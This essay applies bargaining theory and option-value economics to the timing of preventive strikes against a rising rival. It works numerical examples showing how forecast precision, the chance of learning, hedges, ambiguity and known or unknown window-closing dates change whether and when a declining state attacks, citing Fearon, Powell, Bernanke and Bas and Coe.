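# Forecast precision and the timing of preventive strikes against a rising rival

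## Why a declining state might attack now

When a state expects a rival to overtake it, it can attack while it still has the advantage, postpone the decision, or accept the decline and look for another way to live with a stronger rival. An attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger is a preventive attack. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Yet many declining states have chosen not to attack. Britain did not fight the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons.

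A state's intelligence service may estimate that a rival's breakthrough is eighteen months away, give or take a few weeks, or it may know only that the rival is growing and that nobody can say how far the growth will go. It is not obvious whether this difference should change the state's decision about attacking, or in which direction. Answering that requires first explaining why a state would attack a rival that is not about to attack it.

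### Prevention and preemption

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), treats preventive war as a strategy in which a state uses force "to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power" between itself and another state. The logic is "better now than later". The declining state fears that its bargaining position will weaken, that its rival will demand more, and that it would have to fight any later war on worse terms.

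Preemption also follows the logic of "better now than later", but over days or hours. A preemptive attacker believes that the other side is about to strike and wants the advantage of going first, though it would prefer no war at all. A preventive attacker wants a war soon because it expects a worse one later. Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), classifies Israel's bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981 as preventive and its attack on Egypt's airfields in 1967 as preemptive. Both were air raids, so the distinction does not depend on the scale of the force.

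Levy deliberately keeps the definition narrow. Other scholars include attacks meant to protect a state's prestige or rescue a collapsing international order, which he thinks lumps together too many different causes. But the rival need not overtake the attacker. A smaller shift in power can be enough if it carries the rival over a threshold, most clearly the nuclear one. Levy also prefers to treat prevention as a motive for war rather than a type of war, because he knows of no war that this motive alone was enough to cause.

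Governments have a reason to call preventive strikes preemptive, because the law of self-defense is far more permissive of preemption. When Israel struck Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, senior Israeli politicians called the attack preemptive. Matthias Goldmann, a law professor quoted in DW's *Israel's Iran attack sparks legal debate* (2025), said that self-defense requires an imminent attack and that none was coming from Iran. TRT World's *From Iraq to Iran, why does the US 'preemptive' strike doctrine sound* (2026) reported the same dispute over the word after the American strikes on Iran in 2026. Writing on AI also uses the term loosely. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops AI far more capable than people, but such a war would be preventive in Levy's sense because its motive is a coming shift in power.

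### Why the two sides cannot settle

War destroys things that both sides value, so there ought to be some division of the stakes that each side would prefer to fighting. Any explanation of war between calculating governments has to include why they fail to agree on such a division. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two main answers. One is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, which he used to explain preventive war.

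A declining state has little reason to trust a rising rival's promise not to exploit its future strength. The rival would often be glad to make that promise if it would avert an attack today, but no court or police force can hold states to their promises, and the rival will have every reason to demand more once it is stronger.

Two governments can go to war even when they agree about who is stronger, how fast the balance is moving and what each of them wants. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it can have this fear without expecting to be invaded. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on oil.

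The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year over any new demand, the rival would gain nothing by growing stronger, and the declining state would have no reason to attack now. It cannot do this, because next year it will be better off giving way than fighting. According to Fearon, the rival can sometimes avert an attack by giving up part of its new strength. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation" as an example. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, which left the others with less reason to attack.

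Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by a large amount in a short time, whatever the source of the shift. This mechanism also covers preemption, which is therefore closer to prevention in theory than in law. When striking first brings a big advantage, a state that keeps negotiating for another day gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which also shifts power.

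### When attacking now pays

In Fearon's model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*. From the next period onward, its chance is *p* − Δ, where Δ is the size of the power shift. War reduces its payoff by *c* per period (Fearon subtracts a single lump sum, which is equivalent when spread over time). The state values a benefit one period away at δ times the same benefit today, so a δ close to 1 means a patient state.

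If it attacks now, it expects *p* − *c* in every period, which adds up to:

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − δ)

If it does not attack, the rival will later concede only what the declining state could win by fighting, *p* − Δ − *c* per period. Today the rival can be more generous, but it cannot hand over more than the whole benefit. The best peace on offer is therefore worth:

1 + δ(*p* − Δ − *c*) / (1 − δ)

Attacking is better when the first sum is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

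δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − *p* + *c*)

The left side is the loss that the power shift causes in each later period, discounted by one period. The bracketed term 1 − *p* + *c* is the most that the rival can offer today beyond what war would yield today, and the factor 1 − δ spreads that one-time concession over all the periods to come. The declining state attacks when the concession is too small to offset the loss.

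If *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, war today is worth 4, and a permanent drop in *p* of about 7 percentage points is enough to make attack the better choice. These numbers are illustrative and not drawn from any real pair of states. Because a permanent loss accumulates, the rival has to offset each point of decline with nine points of today's benefit, and it soon runs out of benefit to give.

| Size of the shift | Rival's later concession, per period | Concession needed today to avert war | Result |
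|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | Peace |
| 5 points | 0.35 | 0.85 | Peace |
| 10 points | 0.30 | 1.30 (more than exists) | Attack |
| 20 points | 0.20 | 2.20 (more than exists) | Attack |

The speed of decline matters as much as its size. If the state loses 40 points at a rate of 4 per period over ten periods, the rival can buy it off every time, and war never occurs even though the total decline is about six times the 7-point threshold. The threshold also depends on patience, falling to roughly 3 points when δ is 0.95 and rising to 15 when δ is 0.8.

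The same formula accounts for many of the factors that Levy says strengthen or weaken the preventive motive. He expects attack to be more likely when the shift in power is larger and when war would be less damaging and easier to win, and the formula gives the same result. Elected leaders, who face the harm of a war now but can leave the harm of delay to their successors, behave like a state with a low δ. Whether the shift is permanent also matters. With the numbers above, if the shift lasted one period and then reversed, the declining state would wait however large the shift was, provided the rival did not attack during that period. Levy reports that Britain expected Germany's advantage in the mid-1930s to be temporary, and that this was the critical factor behind appeasement.

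The 7-point threshold depends heavily on who holds the bargaining power after the shift, so it is not a general finding. In the calculation above, the rival holds that power and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's 2006 version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those savings itself. If war destroys a third of the benefit, which leaves war today worth the same 4 to the declining state, attacking is the better choice only if the shift exceeds 60 points in one period, and 60 points is the state's entire chance of victory.

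Powell had doubts about how often shifts are large enough. His later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, notes that a declining state can usually offset part of its decline by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence he could cite came from American state legislatures, where parties that expect to lose power limit what their successors can do, and he acknowledged that this has limited relevance where institutions are weak. The formula also takes the shift as given, but many rivals choose to build up. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Matthew Kocher relays an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that a fully visible build-up can be deterred before it starts.

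### Where the forecast comes in

So far the declining state has known Δ. Suppose instead that it gives even odds to no shift and to a shift of 10 points. The best available peace is worth 4.6 if there is no shift and 3.7 if there is one, or 4.15 on average, which is the same as for a state certain of a 5-point shift. War today is worth 4 to both the uncertain state and the certain one, so neither attacks. If the average shift were 8 points, both would attack, however widely the possible sizes were spread around it.

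This happens because the value of peace falls linearly as Δ grows, so only the average of Δ matters. The result assumes a risk-neutral state, but Levy cites evidence that people facing losses tend to gamble. It also fails for shifts so large that the state would no longer fight afterward, since its share cannot fall below zero. Within those limits, a state that must make a final decision today gains nothing from a more precise forecast with the same average. Precision matters only if the state can act later, or if the forecast changes before it acts. A state that could find out which case it was in and still strike on tolerable terms would have a reason to wait, which economists call option value.

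This leads to the hypothesis that vague forecasts should favor waiting and hedging, where a hedge is any measure short of attack that reduces the harm if the rival does rise. Precise forecasts should push the state to strike at its last opportunity, because it knows both what is coming and how long it can safely wait.

A forecast can be vague about the size of a shift in power but precise about its date, or the reverse. Governments can predict fairly well when a rival will finish a railway to carry troops to the frontier, but can only guess how it would affect a war. With a nuclear program, they often have a good idea of how a bomb would change the balance of power but disagree about when it will be ready. In practice, leaders may not treat size and timing separately. Levy suggests that when they do not know how far a rival will rise, they use the speed of its rise as a clue.

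## What waiting is worth when the forecast is vague

The theory of option value began with decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices that permanently destroy a natural area while its future value is still unknown, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. In it, an owner can permanently develop a tract of land now or next year, and by next year will know whether it is worth more developed or preserved.

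A naive calculation replaces each uncertain value with its average and picks the larger one. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have done this. But an owner who waits can choose after learning the answer, and that is never worse on average:

E[max(*D*, *P*)] ≥ max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

Here *D* and *P* are next year's values of development and preservation, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The gap between the two sides is the option value. Economists later extended the idea to factories and other business investments, most fully in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). They compare an investor who has not yet committed to the holder of a financial option, who has the right but not the obligation to buy at a set price. A declining state is in a similar position because it can choose whether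 to attack, but it loses that choice once it does.

The value of waiting came up in a public argument about preventive war in 2004. The American judge Richard Posner defended such wars with a cost-benefit calculation, quoted in Healy's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005). In his example, a rival has a 0.5 chance of attacking once it has built up its forces, and the attack would cost the victim 100. The victim therefore weighs an expected cost of 50 against the cost of acting first. In *Preventive War Commentary* (2004), Posner accepted that the likelihood and size of a future attack are hard to judge, but did not find this a compelling argument against preventive war. A reader commenting on the blog post *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004) objected that starting a war is irreversible. A state that attacks today gives up the chance to start the same war later, perhaps on better terms,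 and the calculation should count that as a cost.

The reader was right about the method, but it can still favor attacking, because the terms may also get worse with time. Once the rival has risen, the state cannot undo its decision to wait, just as it cannot undo an attack.

### A strike now or a strike later

Suppose the declining state loses 40 if it attacks now and 50 if it attacks later, when the rival is stronger. These figures cover all losses from attacking, including the rival's retaliation. If the state never attacks and the rival rises, the state loses 100. The rise has probability *q*. If the state waits, it has a probability *r* of finding out, while it can still strike, whether the rival will rise. Otherwise it learns nothing and has to choose between striking anyway, which loses it 50, and not striking, which risks a loss of 100.

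For simplicity, the calculation assumes that a strike always works, that the state can always strike later, that it wants the lowest average loss, and that the rival does not react. Gauthier's *The Risk of War* drops the last assumption by combining option theory with a game between two countries.

Waiting then costs, on average:

*r* × 50*q* + (1 − *r*) × min(50, 100*q*)

The first term covers the case where the state learns the truth and strikes only if the rival is going to rise. The second covers the case where it learns nothing and picks whichever of its two remaining choices has the lower expected loss.

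When *q* is 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 50 − 25*r*. This is less than 40, the loss from striking now, only if *r* exceeds 0.4, so a state with a 30 percent chance of learning in time should strike now, while one with a 60 percent chance should wait. When *q* is 0.9, the expected loss from waiting is 50 − 5*r*. This is 45 even for a state that is certain to learn in time, so a state should strike now whatever *r* is.

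| Probability of the rise (*q*) | Cost of waiting if the state never learns | Cost of waiting if it always learns | Chance of learning in time that makes waiting better than striking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 15 | None needed |
| 0.4 | 40 | 20 | Anything above zero |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | Above 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | Above 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 35 | Above 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | Waiting can only tie |
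| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | Waiting always loses |

At low probabilities the state holds back even if it will never learn anything more, because the threat is too unlikely to justify a war. Between 0.4 and 0.8 the choice depends on whether the state expects to learn more. This resembles the standard result for a single decision maker who can gather information before acting, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. As *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) summarizes it, someone who can easily get information should gather it at intermediate beliefs and act at once at extreme ones.

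At *q* = 0.5 with certain learning, the state does 15 better by waiting than by striking now. Learning is worth 25 because it cuts the loss from waiting from 50 to 25, but delay adds 10 to the loss from a strike. Environmental economists would call the 25 the option value, while Dixit and Pindyck's definition gives 15. Fisher's argument that the two definitions are equivalent holds only if the decision maker would also have waited with no prospect of learning, and here the state would have attacked.

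### Uncertainty that does not clear

The economist Ben Bernanke, later chair of the US Federal Reserve, gave a general rule for such choices. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, an investor should commit now only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that new information will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the strike example, delay costs 10. The mistake is to attack a rival that would not have risen, which wastes a strike that the state could have avoided for nothing. When *q* is at least 0.5, the rule is to strike now if:

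10 > 50 × *r* × (1 − *q*)

The right side is 25*r* at *q* = 0.5 and only 5*r* at *q* = 0.9, which gives the same answers as before.

In this formula, the value of waiting to invest depends on the chance of bad news about the project, and the chance of good news adds nothing. The economist Yishay Maoz calls this the "Bad News Principle". For a state considering a strike, the equivalent of bad news is reassuring news about the rival, because it could give the state a reason not to strike. After alarming news, the state would still strike, but later and against a stronger rival.

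The severity of the threat can have no effect on the decision to wait. If the rival's rise would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the state with *q* = 0.5 would still need a 40 percent chance of learning in time to justify waiting. It would strike, at a loss of 50, after alarming news or no news, so it would never suffer the larger loss. A severe threat therefore does not by itself justify attacking immediately. This holds only if the state can still strike later. If it might lose that option without warning, the severity of the threat matters again.

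Bernanke adds that uncertainty doesn't affect whether to invest now if it is unlikely to be resolved soon. The OECD likewise says that uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual cost-benefit rule for public projects only if there is also an opportunity to learn. A state that knows little about its rival and expects to know no more next year gains no option value by waiting, so it should compare averages, as Posner did.

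The common belief that uncertainty favors delay comes partly from models in which uncertainty and learning are the same thing. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel 1982), a project's value moves up and down at random, and the investor always knows its current value. Greater volatility makes the future harder to predict, but it also means that the investor will see more change while waiting. In one case, the interest rate is 2 percent, and the project's value has no trend but typically moves by about 14 percent a year. Under the paper's formula, the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If the value is instead expected to shrink by 5 percent a year, the investor should act once the benefits are about 1.2 times the cost.

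Waiting may not reduce a declining state's uncertainty. The state may be unable to tell whether its rival has a secret program, and another year of satellite photographs may not help. The comparison with McDonald and Siegel's investor works much better when the rival has to build something large and visible or let in inspectors.

Bernanke's main example shows how a decision maker who keeps learning can move abruptly from waiting to acting. Oil exporters have unexpectedly formed a cartel, and investors in an importing country do not know whether it will last. At first they doubt it will, and keep building machines that use a lot of energy. As the cartel survives, they become unsure and can stop investing altogether, even though any machine would earn them something. Once they are fairly confident the cartel is permanent, they rush to build energy-saving machines. A declining state that watched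 a rival's program survive year after year might also pause for a long time and then attack suddenly, even though its aims had not changed.

The debate over Iraq was largely about how much the United States could have learned, and how soon. In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2004), argued that the real alternative to invading in March 2003 was to let the United Nations inspectors finish their work. Supporters of an immediate invasion said that the troops could not fight in the summer heat and would be hard to keep waiting in Kuwait until autumn. Quiggin thought these reasons trivial in retrospect. In the terms of the example, delay would have done little harm and the chance of learning in time was high, which are the conditions that most favor waiting.

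He also considered the possibility that the governments already knew their claims about Iraqi weapons were false and had to start the war before those claims were discredited. Waiting has no option value for such a government, because it wants to attack for other reasons and the inspectors' findings could undermine its public case for war.

Nuclear programs often make it riskier to wait for better information. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* discusses waiting until a rival is weeks or months from having enough weapons-grade material for a test. This would let the attacker avoid a war over a program that might still stop. But the article points out that the attacker would then need to be certain of its intelligence. Information tends to improve as the program advances, but if the attacker waits this long, a small error about the program's progress could mean a nuclear response.

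### What a sharper forecast does

So far the state has had to rely on the *q* its intelligence service gave it. Suppose the service can now produce a sharper forecast before the state decides. The new forecast may be higher or lower than the state's current estimate, but the possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to that estimate. If the state puts the probability of the rival's rise at 0.3 but expects the new forecast to average 0.4, it already has reason to believe 0.4 and should have raised its estimate.

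A state that starts at *q* = 0.3 and cannot learn more later does not strike on the vague forecast, because its expected loss is 30 if it accepts the risk and 40 if it strikes. A sharper forecast might raise its estimate to 0.9 a quarter of the time and lower it to 0.1 otherwise, which still averages 0.3. The state strikes whenever the estimate is 0.9, so the sharper forecast raises the chance of a strike from zero to one in four.

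The effect reverses for a state that starts at *q* = 0.5 with a 30 percent chance of learning in time. Its expected loss from waiting is 42.5, so it strikes now if the forecast is vague. A sharp forecast is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and the state waits at 0.1, so the probability of an attack falls from 100 percent to about 50 percent.

If the same state is certain to learn in time whether the rival will rise, the sharp forecast mostly changes when it attacks. With the vague forecast, the state waits, learns the truth and attacks in the half of cases in which the rise is coming. With the sharp forecast, it attacks in slightly more than half of cases, nearly always at once. When the sharp forecast puts the chance of a rise at 0.9, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the rival is harmless, but the state would gain only 5 by removing that doubt and lose 10 by waiting.

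| Starting point | Strikes with the vague forecast | Strikes with the sharp forecast | Strikes on a rival that would not have risen, vague and sharp | Average loss, vague and sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.3, *r* = 0 | None | 25% now | 0% and 2.5% | 30 and 17.5 |
| *q* = 0.5, *r* = 0.3 | 100% now | 50% now, 1.5% later | 50% and 5% | 40 and 24.3 |
| *q* = 0.5, *r* = 1 | 50% later | 50% now, 5% later | 0% and 5% | 25 and 22.5 |

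Whether a more precise forecast leads to more attacks therefore depends on what the state would have done with a vague one. A state that would have held back because the forecast was vague will attack more often, while one that would have attacked because it could not tell friend from threat will attack less often. The hypothesis that precise forecasts push states to strike fits only the first case well, though it is also partly right about a state that would have learned the truth anyway, since that state strikes earlier.

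The new forecast also has to cross the point at which the decision changes. With no prospect of learning, that point is 0.4, so a forecast that moved from 0.3 to either 0.25 or 0.35 would be more informative but wouldn't change the decision.

The state's average loss falls in every row, because the state could always ignore the forecast. The rival, however, can end up worse off. In the top row, its chance of being attacked goes from zero to one in four, and some of those attacks would hit a rival that was never going to rise.

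All this assumes that a forecast of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten. Suppose the rise follows such forecasts only six times out of ten, and the state is certain to learn in time whether it is coming. The state would lose 30 by waiting and 10 more than that by striking at once. A precise forecast that is badly calibrated can be worse than a vague one, because it leads the state to stop looking for evidence.

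### Adding a hedge

Suppose the state can also buy a hedge, such as stronger defenses or a new ally, which costs 3 at the start and reduces the loss from the rival's rise from 100 to 70. Take again the state with *q* = 0.5 and a 30 percent chance of learning in time, which was certain to strike now. If it hedges and waits, its average loss is:

3 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 35 = 35

Striking now still means a loss of 40, so the state waits. The 35 in the last term is half of 70. With the hedge in place, a state that learns nothing prefers not to strike rather than strike blindly at a loss of 50.

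Hedging can make up for a lack of learning. At *q* = 0.5, the expected loss from hedged waiting is 38 − 10*r*, which is below the 40 from striking now even if the state will never learn anything. Without the hedge, waiting is better only if *r* is above 0.4. When *r* is above 0.8, the hedge is not worthwhile, because the state will probably discover the truth in time and rarely need the protection.

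At *q* = 0.9, the state still attacks, because waiting with the hedge brings an average loss of at least 48, more than striking now. A hedge that itself adds a loss of 3 would have to cut the loss from 100 to about 41 to stop this state from attacking. A state at *q* = 0.1 with a 30 percent chance of learning would not hedge either, because hedging would raise its average loss from 8.5 to 9.4. The hypothesis is better supported here, since hedging reduces the average loss when the forecast is vague, and sharper forecasts can remove the reason to hedge whether they put *q* near 0 or near 1.

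The hedge also reverses an earlier result. For the state with *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, a sharp forecast reduced the probability of an attack from 100 percent to about 50 percent. Once the hedge is available, the state with the vague forecast hedges and waits, and attacks only if it learns that the rise is coming, which happens 15 percent of the time. The sharp forecast still leads to an attack about half the time. Precision now makes an attack more than three times as likely, because the state has a good alternative to attacking while it is unsure.

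Real estimates are seldom precise enough to separate 35 from 40. Davis, Murphy and Topel, in *War in Iraq versus Containment*, compared an invasion of Iraq with continued containment, a hedge that combined sanctions with a military presence. Views held before the invasion implied that the war would cost the United States between $100 billion and $870 billion. They estimated that containment would have cost nearly $300 billion, or up to $700 billion after allowing for several security risks. These ranges overlap so much that either policy could have been cheaper. Containment also left a later invasion possible, and a simple comparison of the totals leaves out the value of that option.

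### When the odds themselves are unknown

The state in the example always had a probability, even if it was only 0.5, but governments may not have one. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk with known odds. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix of red and black.

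A common model of ambiguity aversion gives the decision maker a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The decision maker judges each option by the probability in the range that is worst for it, then picks the option whose worst case is least bad. Under this rule, more ambiguity can lengthen or shorten the wait.

Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, found that ambiguity makes a firm wait longer to invest. Their firm can build a factory now or wait to see whether the market booms or slumps. If it builds now, it is stuck with the factory in a slump, while if it waits, it builds only in a boom. More ambiguity lowers the worst-case chance of a boom. This makes both choices look worse, but building now worsens more, so the firm is more inclined to wait.

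Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, give an example in which ambiguity shortens the wait. A project costs 145 and is worth 100 at first, and its value rises or falls by half in each of two periods. After one rise it is worth 150, so investing at once yields a profit of 5. After a second rise it would be worth 225, and the profit would be 80. The investor values a profit one period away at only a fifth of its size. With even odds of a second rise, waiting is worth 8, so the investor waits. If the chance might be as low as a quarter, waiting is worth only 4 in the worst case, so the investor invests at once.

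Miao and Wang explain that the two results differ because ambiguity discourages whichever choice it affects more. Their investor knows exactly what it will get by acting, so all the ambiguity is about waiting. Nishimura and Ozaki's firm remains unsure how its factory will do even after building it.

The same split appears in the strike example. Suppose the state has a 60 percent chance of learning in time. If it puts *q* at 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 35, and it waits. If it can say only that *q* is between 0.3 and 0.7, it judges waiting by the worst case, 0.7, which raises the expected loss to 41. It now strikes, although the midpoint of its range is still 0.5. Vagueness about the rival has caused an attack, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

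Suppose instead that the state is sure of *q* = 0.5 and has a 30 percent chance of learning in time, but does not know how badly a war might go. Losses from either strike could be a quarter higher than expected, reaching 50 now or 62.5 later. In the worst case, the state would lose 50 by striking now but about 44 by waiting, because a state that waits may never fight. The ambiguity therefore leads a state that would otherwise have attacked to wait.

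Quiggin's argument about Iraq rests on the claim that war was a more ambiguous choice than waiting. He thought the consequences of invading were highly unpredictable, whereas over a few months of waiting the threat would either grow or fade. A reader replied that President Bush saw the uncertainty in waiting, because the link between Iraqi weapons and terrorists willing to use them was unknown. Both could be right over different periods, since the possible results of waiting a few months may be easy to describe, while those of living with a stronger rival for a decade are not.

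There is some evidence that people respond differently to risk and ambiguity. Company executives often receive options to buy their employer's shares and can choose when to use them. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, Izhakian and Yermack found that executives hold these options longer when the share price is more volatile, but tend to use them earlier when ambiguity is greater. This fits Miao and Wang's account, since an executive who uses an option and sells the shares knows how much the sale will bring in. A government that starts a war doesn't know what the result will be, so the finding may not apply to it.

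In the model of *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), a decision maker facing more ambiguity gathers evidence for longer, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, the decision maker decides immediately without gathering any.

*Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) shows how fear of the worst case can lead the same person to search for too long or stop too soon. The decision maker in the paper searches for proof that one of two possibilities is true, and must eventually take an irreversible action. After a long search without success, someone who works from a single probability would conclude that the proof does not exist. Someone who fears the worst case worries that it does exist and that the search has been unlucky, so they keep looking for too long. At the beginning of the search, the same person worries that it will be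 futile and can foresee their later indecision. To avoid it, they may stop well before a person with a single probability would think it reasonable. A government that expected its successors to keep asking for one more intelligence report would have a similar reason to settle the question itself, either by attacking or by accepting the rival's rise.

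## Striking before a closing date that is known or unknown

In the strike example, the declining state could always attack later, though with heavier losses. Often a state can't, because the rival may finish its weapon, move its program underground or gain a powerful protector, after which a strike would fail or bring losses too heavy to accept. The state's window is the period before this happens, and the closing date is the moment the window ends.

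### A window that may close without warning

Suppose that a state loses 40 if it strikes, no matter when, and 100 if the window closes while the rival is still a threat. Each year there is a 15 percent chance that the threat disappears on its own, perhaps because the rival's government falls or its program runs out of money. The state learns nothing else by waiting, so its only reason to delay is that the strike may turn out to be unnecessary.

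Let *h* be the closing risk, the chance in any year that the window shuts without warning. A state that waits a year, and then strikes if it still needs to and still can, loses on average:

0.85 × [100*h* + 40(1 − *h*)] = 0.85 × (40 + 60*h*)

Striking now costs 40, so the state should wait only if *h* is below about 12 percent.

If the state expects the window to close in about five years, and thinks the chance of closing is the same in each year it remains open, then *h* is 20 percent. Waiting a year has an expected loss of 44, so the state strikes now. Planning to wait four years would raise the expected loss to about 50, because the window has a 59 percent chance of closing within that time.

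Now suppose the state learns that the window will close in four years. It can wait all four years without risk and strike at the end if the threat is still there. In 48 percent of cases the threat will have dissolved by then, so the state never needs to strike. Its average loss falls from 40 to 21.

The average closing date was five years away in both cases, but the vague forecast led to the earlier attack. This differs from the previous result about the size of a power shift, where a state making a final decision needed to know only the average. A serious chance that the window closes almost immediately is possible even when the average date is years away. A state that could rule out closure in the first two years would wait that long, as the second row of the table shows.

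| Forecast of the closing date | When the state strikes | Chance that it ever strikes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| About five years away, with a 20% risk every year | Now | 100% | 40 |
| Equally likely in any year from the third to the seventh | After two years | 72% | 29 |
| In the fifth year | After four years | 52% | 21 |
| About ten years away, with a 10% risk every year | Never | 0% | 36 |
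| In the tenth year | After nine years | 23% | 9 |

The last two rows fit the original hypothesis. With a closing risk of 10 percent, the state waits, and because it faces the same choice every year, it keeps waiting until either the threat or the window is gone. If it knew the closing date, it would strike at its last opportunity in 23 percent of cases. An unknown date therefore favors waiting only when the closing risk is low. When the risk is high, the state attacks immediately if it doesn't know the date, and knowing the date delays the attack and makes it less likely.

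A precise date can also be wrong. If the window in the third row really closed in the fourth year, a state that trusted the forecast would miss it and lose 52 on average, more than if it had struck at the start. It could protect itself by striking a year early, which raises its average loss only from 21 to 25. Striking early is worthwhile if the chance of losing the final year is above 12 percent, the same threshold as before.

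The severity of the threat matters a great deal when the window can close, though it could be irrelevant when the state was always able to strike later. If the loss from missing the window is 200 instead of 100, the state can tolerate a closing risk of only about 4 percent a year. If the loss is 1,000, the limit is 0.7 percent, and the state would strike now even if it expected the window to stay open for a century. Leaders who regard a threat as existential will therefore find almost any closing risk too high. The chance that the threat dissolves on its own is just as important and at least as hard to estimate. If that chance is 5 percent a year instead of 15, the closing risk the state can tolerate falls from the original 12 percent to 3.5 percent.

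Warnings can partly substitute for a known closing date. If the state notices an approaching closure in time to strike, it loses 40 instead of 100. With a closing risk of 20 percent, it should wait if it expects such a warning more than about 41 percent of the time.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, found a similar pattern for secret tools for breaking into an enemy's computers, which stop working once the enemy finds and repairs the flaw they exploit. They call the chance that an unused tool will still work next year its "persistence", which is 1 − *h* in the notation used here. In their example, each year's stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. An attacker whose tool has a persistence of 10 percent should use it immediately, even when the stakes are 1. If the tool is sure to last, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 4. This attacker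 is waiting for a better occasion, while the declining state hopes that no occasion will arise, but the risk of losing the option gives both a reason to act sooner.

### When a known date does not justify delay

So far we have assumed that the cost of a strike stays at 40. If it rises as the rival grows stronger, the state may be better off striking now, even if it knows exactly how long the window will last. Waiting a year gives it a 15 percent chance of avoiding the strike, so waiting is worthwhile only if the cost grows by less than about 18 percent a year, since 0.85 × 1.18 is roughly 1.

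With growth of 10 percent a year, a strike after four years brings a loss of 59, but the state has to carry it out only 52 percent of the time. Its average loss is therefore 31, so it still waits. With growth of 20 percent, the later strike brings a loss of 83 and the average loss is 43, so the state strikes now. In the earlier example, the loss from a strike rose from 40 to 50. If that rise took place within one year, it would be enough to make the state strike now.

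The expected losses from a strike may also rise suddenly. If the rival will receive modern air defenses in two years, the state has a reason to strike just before they arrive, even if an attack would remain possible afterward.

### Watching a program that may be close to success

If the risk that the window for a strike will close is constant over time, a state either strikes at once or waits indefinitely. But governments have often tolerated a rival's weapons program for years and then attacked it or come close to doing so. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, explain this with a model in which the observing state becomes more suspicious over time.

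In each period, the observer either attacks or offers the rival a division of what they dispute. If the rival rejects the offer, war follows. If it accepts, it can spend the period working on a nuclear weapon. The program has two stages. In any period, the rival completes the first with probability ε and, once it has done so, completes the second with probability λ. It can complete both in a single period. The observer notices a finished weapon immediately but often can't tell how far the program has progressed. In each period, it receives an accurate report of the stage with probability σ and otherwise hears nothing.

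The solution starts from the end. Once the rival has the weapon, power stops shifting and there is no war, but the observer has to make larger concessions from then on. The rival wants those concessions, so unless the two sides have a deal, it always works on the weapon. If the observer knows that the program is in its second stage, it attacks when:

δλ(Δ − *c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>) > (1 − δ)(1 − *p* + *c*<sub>A</sub>)

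This is Bas and Coe's condition, rearranged to match the form of Fearon's. The costs of war per period are *c*<sub>A</sub> for the observer and *c*<sub>B</sub> for the rival. The power shift Δ is multiplied by λ because the weapon may not arrive in this period. The costs of war are subtracted from Δ because the observer makes the offers, as the declining state does in Powell's version.

In one of Bas and Coe's simulated cases, the rival's weapon would cut the observer's chance of winning a war from 90 to 55 percent. War reduces the observer's payoff by 0.05 per period and the rival's by 0.01, and δ is 0.9. With these values, the observer attacks a program it knows is in the second stage if λ is above about 6 percent. If λ is lower, the observer never attacks, and the rival eventually gets the weapon.

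When λ is high enough to justify attacking a second-stage program, the observer usually begins by waiting, because the program is probably still in its first stage. If a report shows that the program has reached the second stage, the observer attacks immediately. If a report shows that it is still in the first stage, the observer stops suspecting otherwise and starts waiting again. If no report comes, the suspicion grows. With ε at 0.3 and λ at 0.1, the observer puts the chance that the program has reached the second stage at 28 percent after one silent period, 60 percent after three and 77 percent after five. The chance that the rival completes the weapon in the next period rises from 3 percent to more than 8. After enough silent periods, the observer may attack without proof.

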